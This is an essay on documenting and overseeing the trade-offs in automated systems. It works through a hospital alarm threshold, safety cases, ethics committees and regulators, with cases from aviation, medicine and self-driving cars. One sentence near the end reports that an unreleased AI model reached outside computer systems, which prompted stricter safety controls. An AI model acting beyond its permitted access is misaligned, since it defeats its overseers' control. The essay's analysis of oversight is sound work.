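| 0.20 | 60 | 360 | |
| 0.10 | 35 | 520 | 6.4 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 760 | 16 |

The hospital chooses 0.05, and its record fits on a page.

| Entry | What the hospital writes |
|---|---|
| Question | How likely must the disease be before the alarm calls a nurse on an adult ward? |
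| Decision | 5% |
| Options rejected | 20%, because it misses 60 ill patients; 10%, because it misses 35 |
| Exchange ratio | We count one missed case as 19 false alarms. We would make the same choice at any ratio above 16. |
| Who gains | Compared with 10%, the alarm catches 15 more ill patients. |
| Who loses | Nurses answer 240 more false alarms, which takes about 48 hours. Other patients wait longer during that time. |
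| Evidence | Records of 10,000 past patients, and a two-week trial in which a false alarm took 12 minutes on average. We don't know whether nurses will respond more slowly after months of false alarms. |
| Decider | The medical director, by name, on the advice of a committee of doctors, nurses and former patients |
| Dissent | The head nurse preferred 10%. She would count a missed case as 12 false alarms, because most false alarms come at night, when each nurse has more patients. |
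| What reopens the decision | More than 900 false alarms per 10,000 patients, more than one alarm in 20 unanswered after ten minutes, any change to the model, or the passing of a year |

Listing the rejected options can change which choice looks best. If the hospital had compared 5% only with 20%, it would have seen 10 false alarms for each extra case caught, and even the head nurse would have accepted 5%. With 10% on the list, she can see that going from 10% to 5% catches 15 more cases but adds 16 false alarms for each one, which is more than she thinks they are worth.

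The ratio and its range show what the disagreement is about. The head nurse and the medical director agree on every figure in the first table, so a bigger study of the model would help them only if it moved the 16 below 12 or above 19. Her reason also suggests a higher threshold at night, an option the committee missed. If the record had contained only the decision, that idea would have been lost when she changed jobs.

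The last entry should list the changes that trigger a new review. Boeing gave MCAS more power in 2016 without repeating its failure analysis, and Epic's sepsis alarm began to go off for many more patients during the pandemic although its threshold had not changed. The hospital therefore needs to review its decision both when the software changes and when the conditions around it change, and someone has to count the alarms.

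The hospital can record only what it knows. If the company that sold the alarm chose a questionable definition of the disease, the hospital's page won't show it, so the company needs its own record. A carmaker can't write a page like this for each of thousands of settings, but it could write one for each setting that noticeably changes how much harm the car does or who suffers it. Porter and colleagues warn that too much information can distract readers from what a developer is really doing. They suggest judging disclosures by the philosopher Paul Grice's rules for conversation, which are roughly to give the right amount of information and to be truthful, relevant and clear.

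### Do people use such records?

Several aviation and medical cases show what happened after someone recorded information. Boeing filed its ten-second simulator result but kept the design that depended on a faster reaction. NHS Blood and Transplant published how its liver score worked, but few people noticed that the score put young adults at a disadvantage. OPTN, by contrast, quickly corrected its lung score for patients with blood type O.

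OPTN was already comparing transplant rates with what it had expected, whereas the Boeing employees who knew about the simulator result had no duty to tell the regulator. A record is probably more likely to change a decision if somebody has the job of reading it and the power to act on it. A few cases can't show how often this happens, especially because investigators tend to study the records that failed.

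Burr and Leslie argue that building a safety case helps a team find weak evidence and gaps in its reasoning. This is plausible, but they did not measure it. Porter and colleagues would count PRAISE as a success if teams can complete it, it raises issues that other methods miss, and it leads to changes that make the outcome fairer. However, they applied it only to the imaginary taxi service. A proper test would give the template to some design teams and not to others, then compare the systems they built.

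### Should the record be public?

Companies have good reason to fear that a lawyer might use a written trade-off against them. In a 1973 memo, Edward Ivey, an engineer at General Motors, estimated that deaths in fuel fires cost the company about $2.40 per car, counting each death as $200,000. The memo became evidence in a lawsuit by six people who were burned in a Chevrolet Malibu. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury awarded them $4.9 billion, which the judge cut to about $1.2 billion. A lawyer could similarly present the hospital's ratio as proof that the hospital thought a patient was worth 19 false alarms.

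A company that writes nothing down does not make patients or drivers any safer, because its software still contains a ratio. Secrecy can also be deadly. Cooper and Levy cite a faulty ignition switch that General Motors concealed for ten years and that led to at least 124 deaths.

Legislators could protect honest records from misuse in court. US law already keeps the NTSB's conclusions about accidents out of damages claims. The same protection for trade-off records would encourage candour, but it would take evidence away from injured people, and Cooper and Levy want to make it easier for those people to win compensation. A narrower rule seems better, under which courts would refuse to treat the mere existence of a trade-off as negligence but still let a victim argue that the company chose an unreasonable one.

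Commercial secrecy is a stronger reason to withhold source code than to withhold a ratio. A competitor could not copy the hospital's alarm from the number 19 alone. A carmaker's complete cost function might be more useful to a rival, but the company could publish only the few penalties that matter most to other road users.

People might also exploit a published record. A driver who knows exactly how much space a self-driving car leaves could cut in front of it, although people who often drive near these cars would soon learn this by watching. A doctor who knows how an organ score is calculated could choose a treatment because it raises a patient's priority. OPTN publishes its lung formula anyway, and patients could hardly challenge the formula if it were secret. Where the danger is serious, a company could keep the exact setting private and still publish its reasons.

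The AI Act relies mainly on confidential disclosure. Authorities can see a provider's documentation and, under specific conditions, its source code (European Commission, *Article 74*), but they must protect any trade secrets they find (Future of Life Institute, *Article 78*). Since the 2026 amendment, public bodies that protect fundamental rights can also request the documents through those authorities when their work requires it. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) warns that claims of trade secrecy can still make enforcement harder. It also describes companies that split development between several legal entities to obscure which one is responsible, though responsibility under the act depends on who actually controls the system.

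Confidential disclosure could have let a regulator question Uber's braking delay without giving the software to competitors. But pedestrians and patients can't see what is disclosed confidentially, and it works only if the regulator understands what it receives. The FAA, for example, got its information about MCAS in fragments and did not put them together.

A hospital or carmaker could therefore publish the one-page record and give the regulator the detailed evidence and, if necessary, the code. The public version might leave out dissenters' names, since people may keep quiet if they fear the consequences, as some of Boeing's representatives did. It should still include their reasons, because a patient who wants to challenge the threshold may find that a nurse has already argued against it.

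## Who checks the decision, before and after deployment?

Before a product is deployed, a company's ethics board, an outside committee, a reviewer of the safety case or a regulator may examine the trade-offs in its design, though few products go through all four checks. After deployment, investigators and monitoring programmes can find problems that the earlier checks missed, but by then people may have been hurt.

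### A company's own ethics board

Axon, which sells Taser stun guns and body cameras to police forces, had an ethics board of experts in technology, policing and privacy. In 2022 it consulted the board about a small trial of a drone that could fire a Taser, which police would use only where an officer might otherwise fire a gun. This might save lives, but the drone would also let police use force from a distance, and perhaps more often. The board voted 8 to 4 against the trial, according to the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022). The board also specified the controls it would want if Axon went ahead anyway, and began work on a public report.

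On 2 June, nine days after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced a much larger plan to station Taser drones, triggered by AI surveillance, in schools and other public places. Barry Friedman, who had chaired the board, said in The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) that he had begged the chief executive, Rick Smith, to consult the board before going public, as its operating principles required. Nine of the twelve members resigned within a week.

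Smith argued that the drone could save lives and that the idea belonged in the public debate about school safety, according to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022). That is a reasonable argument for holding the debate, but not for starting it before the board had published its report.

The members had always known that they were only advisers, but they credit the board with influencing Axon's decisions to keep facial recognition out of its products and to withdraw a tool that collected social media data. When Axon ignored its duty to consult them, they could only protest or leave. Axon halted the drone project as they left, though outside criticism may have mattered as much as the resignations. It later bought a military drone maker, after most of the people who might have objected from inside had gone.

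A company could give its board the right to delay a launch until the board has published its advice. The company would still make the decision and answer for it, but customers and legislators would hear the board's objections before the launch.

### Would another committee decide the same way?

Research ethics committees have more power than Axon's board had. A medical study in Britain's National Health Service generally cannot start without a committee's approval, and the committee has to weigh the risks to participants against the expected benefits. These committees rarely consider alarm thresholds, but researchers can test how consistent the committees are by sending the same study to several of them.

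Gale, Hyde and Modi (2016), in *Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial*, sent the same application to 12 research ethics committees without telling the members that other committees had received it. The trial would compare two common ways of feeding premature babies around the time of a blood transfusion. Nobody knew which was less likely to lead to a dangerous gut disease. To make the trial cheaper and quicker, the researchers proposed opt-out consent, in which staff would explain the trial to parents and enrol the baby unless they refused. Nine committees approved the trial, and three rejected it because they considered opt-out consent invalid.

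*Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review* (Trace and Kolstoe, 2017) analysed two similar exercises by England's Health Research Authority, which oversees the committees. The last column of the table gives the chance that two participating committees chosen at random would reach opposite verdicts.

| Study | Committees | In favour | Against | Chance that two committees disagree |
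|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding premature babies | 12 | 9 | 3 | 41% |
| Chinese herbal medicine for urinary infections | 15 | 9 | 6 | 51% |
| Sleeping boxes for newborn babies | 20 | 15 | 5 | 39% |

These figures may overstate the usual level of disagreement. Gale and colleagues deliberately included contentious features and refused to remove them. In the other two exercises, the committees could not question the researchers, and the favourable opinions were provisional, meaning the committee wanted changes before final approval.

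The committees' reasons varied even more than their verdicts. They raised 130 different issues about the herbal medicine study, but only eight came up in more than half of the committees. Trace and Kolstoe could not tell from the minutes why some committees had rejected the study while others had asked for changes. Decisions also differ between countries. *Methodological challenges in European ethics approvals for a genetic epidemiology study* reports that one country refused to let any of its citizens take part in a European study of the genetics of sepsis, and that hospitals within three countries got conflicting decisions.

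So if one hospital's committee approves an alarm threshold of 5%, that is weak evidence that another hospital's committee would. Some of this variation is easy to reduce. Gale and colleagues concluded that the committees needed guidance on opt-out consent, since the same question will come up again. A health service could send the record of one alarm threshold to several hospital committees, as the Health Research Authority does with studies, and write a common policy on the points where they disagree. It should still allow differences that arise because one hospital has fewer nurses.

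### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a very hot pipe in a part of the aircraft with no fire suppression system. The Nimrod's safety case had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000.

Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). He summarised what went wrong in a speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017). The Ministry of Defence had outsourced the safety case to the aircraft's manufacturers. Nobody who flew or maintained the Nimrod at its home base helped to write it, and very few of them knew it existed. The safety case left 40% of the risks without a proper solution, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. The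 ministry accepted it during a PowerPoint presentation.

The ministry had hired another company, QinetiQ, as its adviser, which was supposed to provide an independent check, but the inquiry found that QinetiQ approved the safety case without scrutinising it properly. The London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* quotes the review as saying that many of those involved assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway". The aircraft had been flying for 30 years, so the safety case seemed to them like paperwork about something they already knew.

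Audits were no better at catching such mistakes. Haddon-Cave found that auditors of military safety cases tended to check whether the authors had followed the right process, not whether the argument was sound. An inquiry into a rail crash at Ladbroke Grove in London had heard the same complaint a few years earlier. An auditor of the hospital alarm could make this mistake by confirming that every box in the record was filled in without asking whether a missed case is as bad as 19 false alarms.

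Haddon-Cave still considered safety cases invaluable. He wanted the armed forces and their regulator to write short ones themselves, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He also wanted to call them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming the aircraft was safe. Writing the cases in-house should help the writers understand the aircraft, but if the regulator writes the argument, somebody else has to review it.

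### Do safety cases encourage people to fool themselves?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks the safety case method itself is at fault. She wrote *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) after advising the US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, when many people were recommending safety cases for American oil rigs. Her main objection is confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence for what one already believes and discount evidence against it. She argues in her slides *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems* that engineers who set out to prove a system safe will focus on evidence that it is, and that they can always find some.

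An independent reviewer may not solve this. On an engineers' mailing list, Leveson (2014) argued that reviewers have the same bias, and that no regulator can be an expert in every kind of argument a company might make. Reviewing safety cases properly also takes many people. Britain had about as many offshore inspectors as rigs, and Norway had about 100 specialists for 105 installations, while the United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500 installations. Leveson would rather have regulators prescribe the procedures companies must follow, as they do in civil aviation, which has one of the best safety records.

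Prescriptive rules have a similar weakness. Peter Wilkinson, who regulated North Sea oil platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster, points out in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* that such rules imply that anybody who follows them will be safe, which is no easier to prove. The 737 MAX was approved under the prescriptive system that Leveson prefers, and the people who assessed its flight-control software also believed what they hoped was true.

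Wilkinson accepts that confirmation bias is a problem. He proposes a strong regulator whose well-paid staff challenge every safety case, like those he says Britain and Australia have. This answers Leveson's point about bias better than her point about the number of inspectors, because a country that won't pay for enough of them won't have every safety case challenged.

*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) proposes that, after each step of the argument, the writers of a safety case look for reasons it might be wrong. Some challenges are rebuttals, which are evidence that a claim is false. If the invented hospital alarm missed 50 of 200 ill patients on one ward, that would rebut the claim that it misses at most 25. Other challenges undercut the argument without showing that its conclusion is false. For example, the hospital might discover that the past patients in its test were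 much younger than its current ones.

Neither kind of challenge tests whether 25 was the right limit. Hawkins's example, an insulin pump, also shows how a trade-off can go unnoticed in review. The argument has separate branches for low blood sugar, high blood sugar, and infection. In each branch, the manufacturer must show that it has reduced the risk as far as reasonably practicable. But delivering more insulin makes high blood sugar less likely and low blood sugar more likely. A reviewer who checks one branch at a time could approve both blood-sugar branches without noticing that the manufacturer had traded one danger for the other.

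It is unclear how much safety cases help in practice. A 2003 review that Wilkinson cites found good support for the view that they improved how British companies identified and controlled hazards, and some companies had never before examined their operations so systematically. But *Safety Cases* admits that the evidence for the method's value is poor and that much of it comes from interviews and anecdotes, even though Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who wrote it, work at the university where much of the method originated. *Safety Cases* also says that most other safety activities lack good evidence. Better evidence is hard to get because major accidents are rare and companies that write safety cases differ in many other ways from those that don't. It would be easier to run an experiment on reviewers. Researchers could plant known faults in a set of safety cases and see whether reviewers find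 more of them when told to argue against the system.

Developers of general-purpose AI have also begun to use safety cases. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI described introducing them and requiring a review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders recommended safeguards, other leaders could reject the advice, and a board committee oversaw the decision. OpenAI began rewriting its rules in August 2026 after an unreleased model reached outside computer systems, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Outsiders see much less than these internal reviewers. California law requires large developers to publish their general approach and summaries of their risk assessments, and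 companies that sign the EU's code of practice send a fuller report to the EU's AI Office. Neither gives independent researchers a general right to read and challenge a complete safety case. OpenAI announced in *AI policy window* that it supports a California bill on independent safety assessments, but an assessor could review the value judgements only with access to the reasons behind them.

### Regulators who rely on the manufacturer

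The FAA delegates much of its checking to manufacturers' employees, as it did at Boeing, because it has too few engineers to do it all. Dan Elwell, then its acting head, told Congress in 2019 that ending this delegation would take about 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion. After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress kept delegation but changed the terms in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020:

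- Manufacturers must tell the FAA how any system works, and how it can fail, if it can change the aircraft's flight path or speed without a command from the pilots.
- The FAA must check the assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates its findings on a critical design feature.
- The FAA must approve each employee who acts on its behalf and give them an adviser from its own staff.
- Supervisors who interfere with those employees' work for the FAA can face civil penalties.

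The act would probably have exposed the main problems with MCAS, the 737 MAX's flight-control software. Boeing would have had to give the FAA full details of the system, and the FAA would have had to examine the assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds. But the act mostly deals with facts, and doesn't require a manufacturer to explain why it accepted more false activations in return for fewer missed stalls. An FAA engineer who has all the facts is in a good position to ask for that explanation, but has to think to ask for it.

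The act also set up a panel of independent experts to examine how Boeing and other manufacturers used their delegated powers. In February 2024 the panel reported that Boeing had reorganised the unit in a way that made interference less likely, but that managers still had opportunities to retaliate against the FAA's representatives, particularly when setting their pay and ranking them for layoffs. A law against such pressure is hard to enforce because it is difficult to prove why an employee got a smaller raise.

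### Approving changes in advance

Software often changes after approval, and the trade-offs built into it can change too. In the United States, the maker of a medical device generally needs a new review from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A company could therefore need to submit a new application each time it retrains a machine-learning system on data from more recent patients.

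Since December 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with a medical device. In the plan, the company describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what risks the change might create. It can then make those changes without applying again, as long as it keeps to the plan.

A new alarm threshold can count as one of these changes if the plan covers it. Suppose the maker of the invented hospital alarm starts with a threshold of 5%, at which the alarm catches 180 of 200 ill patients and raises 760 false alarms. The table shows what two possible plans would allow.

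| Limits in the plan | Could the company change the threshold from 5% to 20%? |
|---|---|
| Catch at least 130 ill patients and raise at most 800 false alarms | Yes. The alarm would catch 140 patients and raise 360 false alarms. |
| Catch at least 180 ill patients and raise at most 760 false alarms | No, because it would catch 40 fewer patients. |

Under the first plan, the company could decide, without asking the FDA again, that avoiding 400 false alarms is worth missing 40 more ill patients. The FDA might well refuse such loose limits. In an example from its guidance, which is closer to the second plan, a company retrains a patient monitor to reduce false alarms without making it less sensitive. This lets the company improve its model but not trade one error for the other. The ACAS X team followed a similar rule, because its system had to match the older collision warning system on every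 measure.

The strict plan can also cause harm. If a hospital loses a third of its nurses, 760 false alarms may be too many, and a higher threshold might protect patients better. The company would then have to apply for a new review, unless the FDA had approved a range of thresholds for hospitals to choose from. A range gives hospitals useful freedom, but it makes each hospital's committee responsible for the final trade-off, and committees might choose differently.

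### Is approval the start of an experiment?

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the EU's rules for approving fully automated vehicles. Magnus Eriksson, a researcher at Lund University, argues in *A Laboratory on the Road* (2026) that the approval process never settles whether such a vehicle is safe. Regulators cannot inspect or test in advance everything the software might do in traffic, so they have adapted by limiting where and when the vehicle may drive, testing how the whole system behaves in selected scenarios instead of examining each part, and relying more on road tests and monitoring after sale. As a result, testing a vehicle is no longer clearly separate from using it. Eriksson concludes that the public has become the subject of a continuing experiment, while regulators and companies keep adjusting the rules and the technology.

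The numbers support Eriksson on the uncertainty. The regulation gives an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation for a fleet. A company running 1,500 vehicles for 4,000 hours a year each would accumulate 6 million hours a year. To show with 95% confidence that its fleet meets the limit, it would need about 30 million hours, or five years, without a death. If the vehicles were three times as dangerous as the limit allows, they would kill about nine people in that time. Simulations and records of near misses can give an earlier warning, but only if they predict deaths reliably, and regulators can't confirm that until the vehicles have been on the road for a while.

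Regulators could answer that no approval process can remove this uncertainty. New medicines also go on sale before anyone knows all their rare side effects, and doctors watch for those afterwards. Waiting for certainty would keep vehicles that might save lives off the road. Regulators can also limit the damage from a mistake by restricting how many vehicles there are and where they drive. This is a good answer, though the restriction on numbers won't last. The EU began by allowing small production runs, which for passenger cars means up to 1,500 of each type a year. Sweden's transport agency, Transportstyrelsen, expects future rules to allow unlimited production but still confine the vehicles to particular uses and areas.

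Consent is harder to defend. In the trial of feeding for premature babies, parents could refuse on their child's behalf, and both options were already normal practice. Three of the twelve ethics committees still thought this gave parents too little control. Pedestrians have even less control, because they can't opt out of encountering a self-driving car.

A regulator could reasonably reply that elected governments set speed limits and many other road rules without asking each pedestrian, and that requiring everyone's consent would make any change to traffic impossible. But researchers who run an experiment without individual consent would normally need independent oversight, rules for when to stop, and a duty to publish the results. Regulators could adopt these safeguards for self-driving cars. EU authorities can already withdraw an approval, and manufacturers must report serious incidents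 to them, but the public also needs to know how many injuries would lead an authority to stop a fleet.

Antonio Avenoso, head of the European Transport Safety Council, warns in *Europe is driving blind into the era of assisted driving* (2026) that even simpler systems, which steer and overtake under a driver's supervision, are arriving in Europe faster than the arrangements for monitoring and investigating them. Britain's law on automated vehicles requires the government to publish a yearly report on their performance, which should help outsiders see whether the original standard is working.

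### Reopening the original decision

An accident can force a company to reconsider a trade-off that no earlier check had questioned. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet.

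Pulling over after a minor crash clears the road for other traffic, including ambulances, but it is dangerous if somebody is under the car. Cruise had chosen to have the car move after some kinds of crash. About five weeks after the accident, it recalled 950 vehicles so that they would stay still in more cases. This is how a company should reopen a decision, but Cruise's first reports to the authorities had left out the dragging. The company later agreed to pay $1.5 million to the US road safety regulator, and $500,000 to settle a criminal charge over a false report. Without the car's video, the authorities might have accepted that the car had simply stopped.

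Investigations are also likely to push designers to reduce one kind of error more than the other. A death leads to an inquiry, while a thousand needless stops on a motorway usually don't, so a carmaker will hear much more about braking too late than about braking too often. The opposite can happen in a hospital, where nurses notice every false alarm but somebody has to search the records of patients who set off no alarm to find the missed cases. Checking whether a threshold still strikes the right balance therefore means counting both kinds of error. Aviation authorities did this for collision warnings by recording the needless ones as well as investigating crashes.

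Accident investigators often can't change the decision themselves. The NTSB, for example, can recommend that a regulator or company act but can't force either to. A regulator could address this by setting an expiry date on its approval of a threshold, as the US transplant network did with its emergency weights for lungs. The company would then have to present its counts of both kinds of error and justify the balance between them again before it could keep using the system.
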